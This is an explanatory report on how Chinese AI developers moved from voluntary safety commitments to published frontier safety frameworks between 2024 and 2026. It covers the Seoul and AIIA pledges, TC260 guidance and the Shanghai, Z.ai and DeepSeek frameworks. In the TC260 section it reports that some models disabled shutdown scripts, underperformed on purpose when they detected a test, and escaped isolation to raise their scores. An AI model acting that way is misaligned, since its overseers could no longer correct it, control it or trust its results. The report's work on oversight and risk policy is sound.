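# Chinese AI developers' move to publishing frontier safety frameworks, 2024–2026

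## What a frontier safety framework is and where Chinese developers stood in early 2024

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the severe risks its frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) could pose, sets the point at which each risk becomes unacceptable, and commits to what it will do if that point is reached. In 2024 and 2025, Chinese companies signed two sets of voluntary commitments to manage such risks, one launched at an international summit in Seoul and the other by China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a government-backed trade body. None of them published its own framework until late 2026. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, published one in November with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, and DeepSeek put its policy online on 3 December, as Yicai Global reported in *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*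 (2026).

In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) listed twelve companies with frameworks. Most were American, a few came from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, and none was Chinese. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), from the same month, compared eight developers and listed a framework for each of the five American companies but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. One Chinese framework did exist by then, but it came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute and not a commercial developer. The laboratory had written it with Concordia AI and applied it in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

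### The five parts of a framework

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and a developer piloted the first such policy that September. Developers give these documents different names, and analysts divide their contents differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which borrows from risk management in aviation and nuclear power, uses four headings and 65 criteria. Five parts are enough to tell a framework from a statement of good intentions. The examples here all concern the same imaginary developer.

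- The risks it covers. The developer names the danger that its model could help an amateur black out a city.
- Thresholds. It will treat that danger as unacceptable once the model can take an amateur through the whole attack with no expert helping.
- Tests that show whether the model has reached a threshold. Before each release, outside testers point the model at 20 mock grid control systems. Five break-ins count as reaching the threshold, and a single break-in counts as a warning.
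- Measures tied to each threshold, including when to stop. After one break-in, only vetted customers get access. After five, nobody outside the company does until a retest comes out lower.
- Who decides. A committee of three rules on each release, and its chair can block one against the chief executive's wishes.

Developers often call the unacceptable level a red line. A yellow line is an early warning that stronger safety measures are needed before the model reaches the red line. In the example, the red line is five break-ins and the yellow line is one.

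Published frameworks rarely cover all of this. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them. The median score was 18%, and the highest was 34%. Thresholds often used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. A Chinese company could therefore match its foreign peers without specifying what it would do with a dangerous model.

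### Commitments, test results and legal duties

A voluntary commitment is a signed public promise about safety practice that no law enforces. It may include a promise to write a framework, as the Seoul commitments did, without specifying what the framework will contain. To write the framework, a company has to decide which test results would make it call off a product launch, but it can sign long before making that decision. Signing also doesn't predict conduct very well. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI companies kept their earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights from theft.

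A published test result shows how one model performed, but not what the developer would have done if it had performed worse. For example, Concordia AI published its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) on 26 November 2026, a week before DeepSeek's policy appeared. DeepSeek had commissioned the work, but Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek had no veto over the findings. For that week, the public had an outside assessment of the model but no published policy explaining what DeepSeek would do about a bad one. A company can also publish thresholds without ever publishing the tests, in which case outsiders have to take its word that the model stayed below them.

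Legal duties apply whether or not a company has promised anything. In some places the law now covers the frameworks themselves. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and, as Stelling and colleagues explain, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. In the European Union, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, and signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. But the first American frameworks predate both laws, and Chinese companies had legal duties from 2023 without having frameworks.

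Even when a company has a good framework backed by law, it takes separate evidence to show that the company ran the tests and acted on the results.

### The companies and their open models

Seven commercial developers matter most here. Four are start-ups: Z.ai (called Zhipu AI in 2024), which makes the GLM models; DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou; MiniMax; and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi. The other three are internet giants: Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models; ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes Doubao; and Tencent, which owns WeChat and makes Hunyuan.

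Most of these developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Z.ai releases the weights of its strongest models. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it in June 2026. DeepSeek also publishes its weights and plans to keep doing so, according to Liu (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Alibaba, MiniMax and Moonshot have all released the weights of major models, and Tencent has released part of its Hunyuan family. ByteDance has released the weights of some smaller models but has mostly kept its leading Doubao models closed.

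Open weights change what a framework has to do, because a developer's promise to stop is useful mainly before release and has little effect afterward. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, ban users or switch the model off. It cannot do this with copies that others have downloaded, and it cannot recall them. Training can remove some dangerous knowledge before release, but Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can undo the effects of several known methods.

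Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, argued in July 2026 that AI security comes from openness, not barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). Beijing was then considering limits on overseas access to China's best open models.

### What the state already required

In early 2024, Chinese developers were already subject to binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had led the drafting. Developers had to enter their services in a government registry and carry out a safety self-assessment in the process, as Ng explains in *AI Policy in China*, a talk from autumn 2024. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) counted at least 117 registered generative AI products by spring 2024. Baidu's ERNIE Bot, Zhipu's ChatGLM and ByteDance's Skylark were all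 registered on 31 August 2023.

The self-assessments largely followed a technical document that TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued in February 2024. Its specific requirements covered where training data came from, what was in it, and what the model would say. For example, a developer had to check at least 4,000 samples of its training data, and 96% of them had to pass. TC260 also told developers to watch for "long-term" risks such as deception, self-replication and help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, but it attached no concrete tests to any of them.

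Ng still saw potential in the system. If regulators came to fear that AI could help people build biological weapons, they could simply ask developers to add that risk to the self-assessment.

TC260 has since written much more about severe risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework. The name resembles that of a company's frontier safety framework, but the document is voluntary national guidance. The committee released the first version on 9 September 2024, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), and that version already discussed AI becoming uncontrollable.

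The second version, from September 2025, added material on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, in which TC260 advises developers to keep sensitive data out of training (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). For loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system, TC260 proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control". It also warned that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. In response, it proposed stronger assessment of how flaws spread from open models, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. The second version also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, which SESEC sets out in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. A risk's grade depends on where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has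 spread.

The third version came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Its tone is more urgent. In the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 writes that AI has begun to show signs of speeding up its own improvement, and that people should be alert to the possibility that it will outrun human foresight and control. Citing industry reports, the committee describes models that kept working after a shutdown command by altering or disabling the shutdown script, models that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and models that broke out of isolation into real outside systems to raise their scores. The committee also concedes that users can strip the safety mechanisms out of open models and that no developer can repair every copy.

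Measured against the five parts, the national guidance covers risks and countermeasures at length and offers a rough scale of severity. But it is non-binding and written for the whole industry, so it does not specify which test result would lead Alibaba to hold back a Qwen model. TC260 thanked Alibaba as one of the contributors to the second version. Two months later, the Future of Life Institute found no framework of Alibaba's own.

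Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn the guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would, and standards for labelling AI-generated content have already become binding. Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, interprets the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without rushing out new binding laws.

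### Company practice in spring 2024

The best record of where the companies started is the Spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, which Concordia AI published on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. Concordia AI began the series in October 2023 and released a new edition in July 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI is involved in the field it reports on. It advises companies, holds a post on the AIIA's safety committee, tests models, and later helped to write the Shanghai and Z.ai frameworks. Zhou, Ng and Tse disclose that it had taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and state that none of this money related to their report. The report is unflattering to the companies, which is some reason to believe its findings.

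They describe no company policy with thresholds for severe risks. They call companies' internal arrangements for AI ethics "largely a black box", and the chapter on company practice does not cover MiniMax or Moonshot. The strongest evidence came from the technical papers that developers published with new models. Zhipu described how it trained ChatGLM on human ratings of its answers, a standard method for making a model follow its users' intentions. Zhipu used "safety" to mean avoiding harmful, toxic or controversial content. Tang Jie said he was working on "superalignment", the problem of keeping very advanced AI in line with human values, but Zhipu had published no research on it. DeepSeek wrote in its DeepSeek-V2 paper that its ultimate aim was alignment with human values, but the paper reported no safety benchmark results.

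Other companies had at least begun to write about the subject. Around the turn of the year, Alibaba and Tencent each published a report that discussed frontier risks in some depth. Zhou, Ng and Tse knew of no earlier major reports of this kind from Chinese labs. Tencent's had a full chapter on aligning large models with human values. Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, claimed that nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics. Outsiders could not check the figure, but Ant employees had led the writing of an international standard on testing the security of language models, which lends the claim a little support.

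Chinese developers were not unusual in lacking a framework in early 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks, but hardly anyone else did, and more than half of the twelve that Bengio and colleagues counted date from 2025. It is more telling that Zhipu and DeepSeek reported no tests for dangerous capabilities or behavior on their own models, because Chinese researchers were already building the kind of test a framework needs. Shanghai AI Laboratory had a benchmark with more than 200 questions on topics such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and malware, and a group at Tianjin University had one that tested for power-seeking.

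Some leaders at these companies had gone further than the companies themselves. In March 2024 Chinese and Western experts met in Beijing and agreed on five red lines for AI: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, helping to develop weapons, cyberattacks, and deception. The signatories included Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, who signed in a personal capacity.

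## Voluntary commitments signed in 2024 and 2025

### The Seoul commitments and the Paris deadline

Two months after Zhang Peng endorsed the Beijing red lines, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024 with sixteen signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Samsung. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, and doesn't take their absence as proof that they weren't interested.

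Signatories made eight numbered promises, reproduced in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. The most demanding ones concern thresholds. A company must set the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose that level, give specific examples of situations that would cross it, and monitor how close its models are getting. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all, so just keeping it in-house would not be enough to comply.

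Each company still chooses its own threshold. It should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, which for Zhipu is the Chinese government. But nobody has to approve the result, and a company could set its threshold so high that no model would reach it for years. The main protection against this is that each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France, so outsiders could at least see a lax threshold and object. Companies may change their approach later if they publicly explain why, but the commitments do not provide for extending the deadline.

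On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the British government added more organisations to its official list, according to the update history of its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The regulatory news service MLex (2025) named them as MiniMax, Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Beijing start-up 01.AI.

All three Chinese signatories missed the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list that already includes the companies that joined in February, shows that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had signed but not yet published a framework. MiniMax and 01.AI had almost no time between joining and the summit, although Nvidia and Magic, which joined with them, both have frameworks on METR's list. Zhipu had almost nine months, and published its framework under the name Z.ai in November 2026, 21 months late.

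### The AIIA commitments

By the time of the Paris summit, most leading Chinese developers had signed domestic safety commitments. On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed the AIIA's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The industry ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), has done much of the work on them.

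AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists the signatories in English by their formal company names, several of which are hard to recognise. "DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax, "Zero One Everything" is 01.AI, and "Volcano Engine" is ByteDance's cloud business. The others are Zhipu, Alibaba, Ant Group, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI company. Of the seven developers that matter most here, only Moonshot did not sign, and it didn't sign the Seoul commitments either.

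The companies made six promises:

1. To appoint someone responsible for AI safety, set up a specialist team, and manage risk throughout development and deployment. This includes defining "realistic safety risk baselines" and taking appropriate measures when releasing open models.
2. To have experts red-team each model (attack it to find its weaknesses) before release or update.
3. To protect training data from poisoning, and business and user data from leaks.
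4. To test their infrastructure for security holes and prepare for incidents.
5. To disclose their safety measures and tell the public what each model can do, where it falls short and what risks it may pose.
6. To carry out frontier safety research and share the findings, with attention to AI agents and robots.

Much of this overlaps with the Seoul commitments, but the overlap is thinnest where a frontier safety framework would need the most detail.

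| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before release, with emphasis on reasoning and on fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
| Unacceptable risk | Thresholds, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines", not defined further |
| Duty to stop | No development or deployment if risk can't stay below the threshold | None |
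| Published framework | Due by the Paris summit | None required |
| Responsibility | Assigned roles and sufficient resources | A designated safety leader and a specialist team |
| Outside involvement | An account of how governments, academics and others take part, if at all | A general acceptance of oversight by stakeholders |
| Security | Cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards, especially for unreleased model weights | Detailed measures for data and infrastructure |
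| Open models | No specific clause | "Appropriate" safety measures |

The AIIA commitments go further on some points. Singer notes their fuller requirements on data and infrastructure security, and the commitment on open models suits an industry that releases many of its strongest models openly. But the word "appropriate" might mean anything from months of testing for biological weapons knowledge to a warning on the download page.

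The "baselines" are the closest thing to a threshold. In the Chinese text, they are baselines that fit a company's actual needs. Each company defines its own, doesn't have to tie them to catastrophic harm, and makes no promise about what happens if a model falls short.

Suppose the imaginary developer whose red line was five break-ins on 20 mock grid control systems finds that its next model achieves twelve. If it had signed only the AIIA commitments, it could release the weights immediately without clearly breaking any of them. It would need to have a safety team, run a red-teaming exercise, take some measure it considered appropriate for an open release, and mention the risk in the model's documentation. But it could set its baseline at fifteen break-ins, or choose a baseline that covered offensive content and not cyberattacks. A developer that had kept the Seoul commitments would have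 a published threshold, and if twelve break-ins exceeded it, would have to reduce the risk or hold the model back.

Signing the AIIA commitments doesn't amount to having a frontier safety policy. A signatory might have a stricter, unpublished policy, but its signature isn't evidence of one. DeepSeek's own policy came almost two years after it signed.

CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, advised companies to set explicit criteria for how much frontier risk they would accept. Its example was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which restricts deployment according to a model's risk level. The report cited Alibaba's compliance requirements for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property as its Chinese example of a company setting red lines.

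### The July 2025 revision

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, led the release of the updated China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. Despite its name, it is a list of promises for the whole industry, not a frontier safety framework. According to CAICT's announcement, reposted in Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), it was launched by members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which hosted the session.

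CnAISDA had launched five months earlier, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, as China's self-described counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing bodies, and its founding members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. All are universities, state-backed laboratories or government-affiliated think tanks; none is a commercial developer. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and did not appear set up to test models at home, though some of its members ran their own tests. It still had no dedicated staff or budget later that year, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025). CnAISDA could lend the commitments prestige, but it was not equipped to check whether companies kept them.

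Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) explains that the first five promises stayed the same. The sixth now also commits signatories to assessing and preventing the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", but doesn't name any. A new seventh promise covers international cooperation, including sharing experience in assessing and reducing risk. The lack of named scenarios wasn't due to a lack of awareness, since Yu warned at the same conference session that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

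The July version also dropped the companies' December promise to look for "uncontrollable elements" in applications such as AI agents, which was the closest the commitments came to addressing loss of control. It contains no thresholds either, although AI Frontiers found language about "early warning thresholds" for catastrophic risks in CnAISDA's own founding document.

Five more companies had joined the original 17 by then: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. None of the five is a leading developer of frontier models, and Moonshot had still not joined.

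DeepSeek doesn't seem to have withdrawn from the commitments it signed in December 2024. Concordia AI described the five newcomers on the official website as joining the original 17, and CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round, but that means little because CAICT's announcement doesn't list company signatories and the CnAISDA members behind the launch were research bodies and think tanks.

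### What the alliance did to follow up

CAICT, which runs the alliance's secretariat, asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations. It also encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods, and pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references. Concordia AI took this as a sign that CAICT was serious about implementing the commitments.

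In July, 18 companies disclosed examples of their practices, which Concordia AI found fairly generic and of little help in understanding any individual company. The disclosures were also self-reported, and in its January 2026 report CAICT still described testing their accuracy as something the industry could do in future. The alliance had collected evidence that companies were responding to the commitments, but this evidence did not independently establish whether they were complying.

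### Convergence on promises, and the record on keeping them

Singer made the best-known case for optimism on 28 January 2025, a month after the AIIA commitments appeared and two weeks before the Paris summit. He argued that Chinese and Western developers were making increasingly similar commitments. Both had committed to red-teaming, openness about what their models could and couldn't do, and internal structures for managing safety. Some of the wording was identical, and Singer thought the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese ones.

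Singer also saw a pattern of China launching a domestic version of an international idea before joining the international effort. In 2023, for example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first global AI safety summit. The AIIA commitments might likewise prepare the way for more Chinese companies to sign in Paris. Beijing's involvement also gave the commitments more weight. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups produced recommendations and a voluntary industry pledge that later contributed to binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

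Singer conceded that the Seoul commitments were fundamentally about red lines and the AIIA commitments were not. This may be because Beijing wanted economic growth from AI and did not want to appear to be starting another crackdown on technology companies. The concession weakens Singer's argument considerably. The two sets of companies had converged on safety teams and testing, but the AIIA commitments lacked the clauses that could prevent a developer from launching a product.

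MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments ten days after Singer's article, which had hoped some Chinese companies would. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance did not. By METR's count in December 2025, only two other companies, Nvidia and Magic, had joined since Seoul. The new signatures did not lead to frameworks. In 2025, AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and it called compliance around the world "patchy".

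The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, reviewed the sixteen original signatories just after the Paris summit deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of their commitment, including Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral. It also found vague risk thresholds throughout, including at OpenAI and Microsoft.

On METR's list, 12 of the 17 signatories from outside China had published a framework. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing that METR counted. All three Chinese signatories had missed the promise, compared with a minority of those from outside China.

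By July 2026, the leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Even these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI faced no comparable legal requirement in China to publish a framework.

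## Frameworks published in 2025 and 2026

### The Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and the second in July 2026.

The framework has six stages: identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. A developer identifies the severe harms its model could contribute to and sets red and yellow lines for each one. It then analyses the model, mainly by testing it, to see which lines the model has crossed, and evaluates the results by placing the model in a green, yellow or red zone. Mitigation means applying the safeguards for that zone, and governance covers who supervises the other stages.

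Each yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to a red-line outcome. The laboratory works out both kinds of line by considering where the model runs, who or what could cause the harm, and what the model can do. For example, a model that can find flaws in power-grid software is less worrying on a monitored research server than on a criminal gang's computers.

A green-zone model is fit for routine use as long as the developer keeps monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. For a red-zone model, the developer suspends development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk. For the imaginary developer with 20 mock grid control systems, no break-ins would mean green, one to four yellow, and five or more red.

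The Shanghai framework covers all five parts of a frontier safety framework. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the companion document that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, explains that version 2.0 sets specific red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The yellow-zone measures include checking users' identities, filtering an online service's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy the model. For decision-making, version 2.0 describes the risk committees and review boards that a developer should have. The laboratory can't set one up at Alibaba, however, and its red-zone rating doesn't oblige Alibaba to hold back a model.

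### How the laboratory rated actual models

The laboratory has applied the framework to other developers' models. The July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covers 18 of them, none of which crossed a red line. Six are from Alibaba, two from DeepSeek, and ten from American and French developers.

| Risk area | Where the laboratory placed the models |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green |
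| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical harm | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone given |

Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering. The biological and chemical result means only that the laboratory couldn't rule out that most models had crossed a yellow line. It wanted more detailed study of the threats before claiming anything further. It also noticed that newer models tended to get worse safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

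A yellow rating should lead to a controlled release, but 13 of the 18 models were open-weight, so their developers had already given up control of downloaded copies.

An updated edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* followed in February 2026. The laboratory tested 13 models, eight of them Chinese, including at least one each from Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu, Tencent and Alibaba. DeepSeek was the only one of the seven leading developers missing. The update covers five areas and leaves out biological and chemical harm, where the earlier results had been least conclusive. Its overview table also omits the July table's column of risk zones.

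The laboratory added 17 complex scenarios to its tests of autonomous cyberattacks, for a total of 32 environments. In a separate set of hacking puzzles, models solved easy and medium tasks quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They were also bad at recovering from their own mistakes. In the deception tests, models became dishonest on unrelated subjects when flawed examples made up only 1–5% of the training data. Reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier generations, and the laboratory found a training method that cut opinion shifts in its persuasion tests by up to 62%. Adding safety reminders to an agent's instructions gave only superficial protection against unsafe habits that the agent picked up as it built its own memory and tools.

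By early 2026, outsiders had tested models from all seven developers under a published Chinese framework, but the developers still hadn't said which results would lead them to withhold a model.

### Z.ai's framework for open weights

Five people from Concordia AI and three from Z.ai wrote the November 2026 framework for open weights because identity checks and filters don't work on downloaded copies of a model. It goes through the six stages of the Shanghai framework, identifies the steps that depend on the developer keeping control of the model, and suggests replacements.

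Tse and colleagues mainly conclude that developers should treat an open-weight model as having crossed a threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. An open-weight release is available to everyone at once, from ordinary users with no technical skill to teams with resources like a developer's own. If one skilled team removes the safeguards and uploads the altered model, ordinary users can use it too.

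Tse and colleagues don't specify how much lower. They recommend an overall judgement that weighs the model's capability, its likely users and where it could run against society's ability to absorb the harm. For example, a model with dangerous biological knowledge is easier to tolerate if companies that make DNA to order must screen their customers' requests. This is sensible, but Tse and colleagues accept that two developers who follow the advice carefully will sometimes make opposite decisions about the same model.

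Tse and colleagues give more definite advice on testing. They say testers should alter a model as a capable attacker might, for example by training it further, and then measure how dangerous it has become. Ordinary tests show only a lower bound on what someone could do with the weights. Because a little further training can undo many safeguards, they have more confidence in keeping hazardous material out of the original training data, although a user can still supply that material later.

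The developer should then work out the marginal risk, meaning the harm a release would add beyond what people can already do with existing tools and models. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them needs standardised tests, and one well below them needs only light checks.

The result leads to one of three release options:

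- Green: publish the weights, as long as the risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that others have tampered with.
- Yellow: restrict or stage the release. The developer can give vetted researchers access first, or offer the model online while it decides about the weights. Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's own staged release of GLM-5.3.
- Red: suspend the release and evaluate again. If the developer only discovers the danger after publishing the weights, it has to rely on hosting platforms and other companies to limit the damage.

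The list of risks covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control, even though the framework adopts version 2.0's red lines for it. Tse and colleagues say they left it out because there is no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse than closed release does, and that they will add it if such evidence appears. The omission is debatable because nobody could switch off every downloaded copy of a model that started resisting shutdown.

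The document does not bind Z.ai. It sets out what developers in general "should" do, without committing Z.ai to a threshold, a test or a pause for its next GLM model. It also does not identify anyone at Z.ai who would make the decision. The GLM-5.3 example describes what the company did once and does not oblige it to do the same for later models.

The framework advises against publishing the weights of a red-zone model, but Z.ai does not promise in it to follow that advice. It is therefore hard to say that the document fully meets the Seoul commitments, in which Z.ai promised to set thresholds for its own models and hold back any model it couldn't keep below them. Three Z.ai employees helped write the framework, which is some reason to think the company agrees with it.

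### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek's policy sets out what the company itself will do. 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that the 12-page document is a public summary of the company's internal framework. The document covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek defines loss of control broadly, to include self-replication, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals.

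In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second question matters because, as Liu explains, DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that tends to.

The answer to the third question depends on how people will get the model, because the filters on DeepSeek's website and API (the interface that other companies' software uses to access the model) don't come with the downloaded weights. DeepSeek therefore approves online service and open-weight release separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Before any open-weight release, the company also has to test the model again in all four areas with those filters off, so a model could be approved for the website but not for download.

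DeepSeek then gives the model a tier in each area by comparing it with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed models at the time. TechNode notes in *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) that the model's overall ranking doesn't count. 程 (2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
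|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards (preferably ones that still work after release), consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

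In its red-line analysis, DeepSeek refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. It can suspend the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026).

A new AI ethics committee makes the decisions. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Its members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams testing models must be independent of the teams releasing them. With each release, DeepSeek will publish a model card that summarises the test results, including any from outside evaluators, and gives the reasons for the decision.

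DeepSeek's policy covers all five parts of a framework, which no Chinese company, including Z.ai, is known to have done before for its own models. The thresholds are the weakest part. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers. It also doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models, so the public may learn that the committee found the margin sufficient without learning how wide it was.

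The committee's members are mostly DeepSeek's own staff, including some from teams with a product to launch. Liu doubts that companies will always stick to such policies when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

### How a model can change tier without changing

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model and tests it on 100 hacking tasks. The strongest open-weight model solves 50, the best closed model solves 80, and DeepSeek's model solves 60. In the other three areas it is weaker than the strongest open models. (A real comparison would be messier, since DeepSeek doesn't use a single score.)

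| Risk area | Tier at first | Tier after a rival releases weights that solve 65 hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | L2 | L1 |
| Chemical and biological risks | L1 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | L1 | L1 |
| Loss of control | L1 | L1 |

At first, the model's L2 rating for cyberattacks means that DeepSeek can't publish the weights without a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. Once the rival's model is out, DeepSeek needs neither, even though its own model still solves the same 60 tasks. DeepSeek still has to run its standard assessment, including the test without filters, and can still decide that the risk is unacceptable.

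The argument for L1 releases is that they add little marginal risk. An attacker who wants the best free hacking tool would download a rival's stronger model, so withholding a weaker one achieves little. An L1 release can't raise the level of the best open model in any area, because by definition a stronger one is already available.

The problem is that the reference points keep rising. If several companies take turns releasing open models that solve 55, 60, 65, 70, 75 and then 80 tasks, each model adds only five to the one before, but together they take open models from 50 tasks to 80. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases even when each release looks acceptable. They want developers to review regularly whether the overall trend calls for a different threshold. The upper boundary can also move. If the best closed model improved from 80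 tasks to 95, a DeepSeek model that solved 85 would fall from L3 to L2 without anyone having released any weights.

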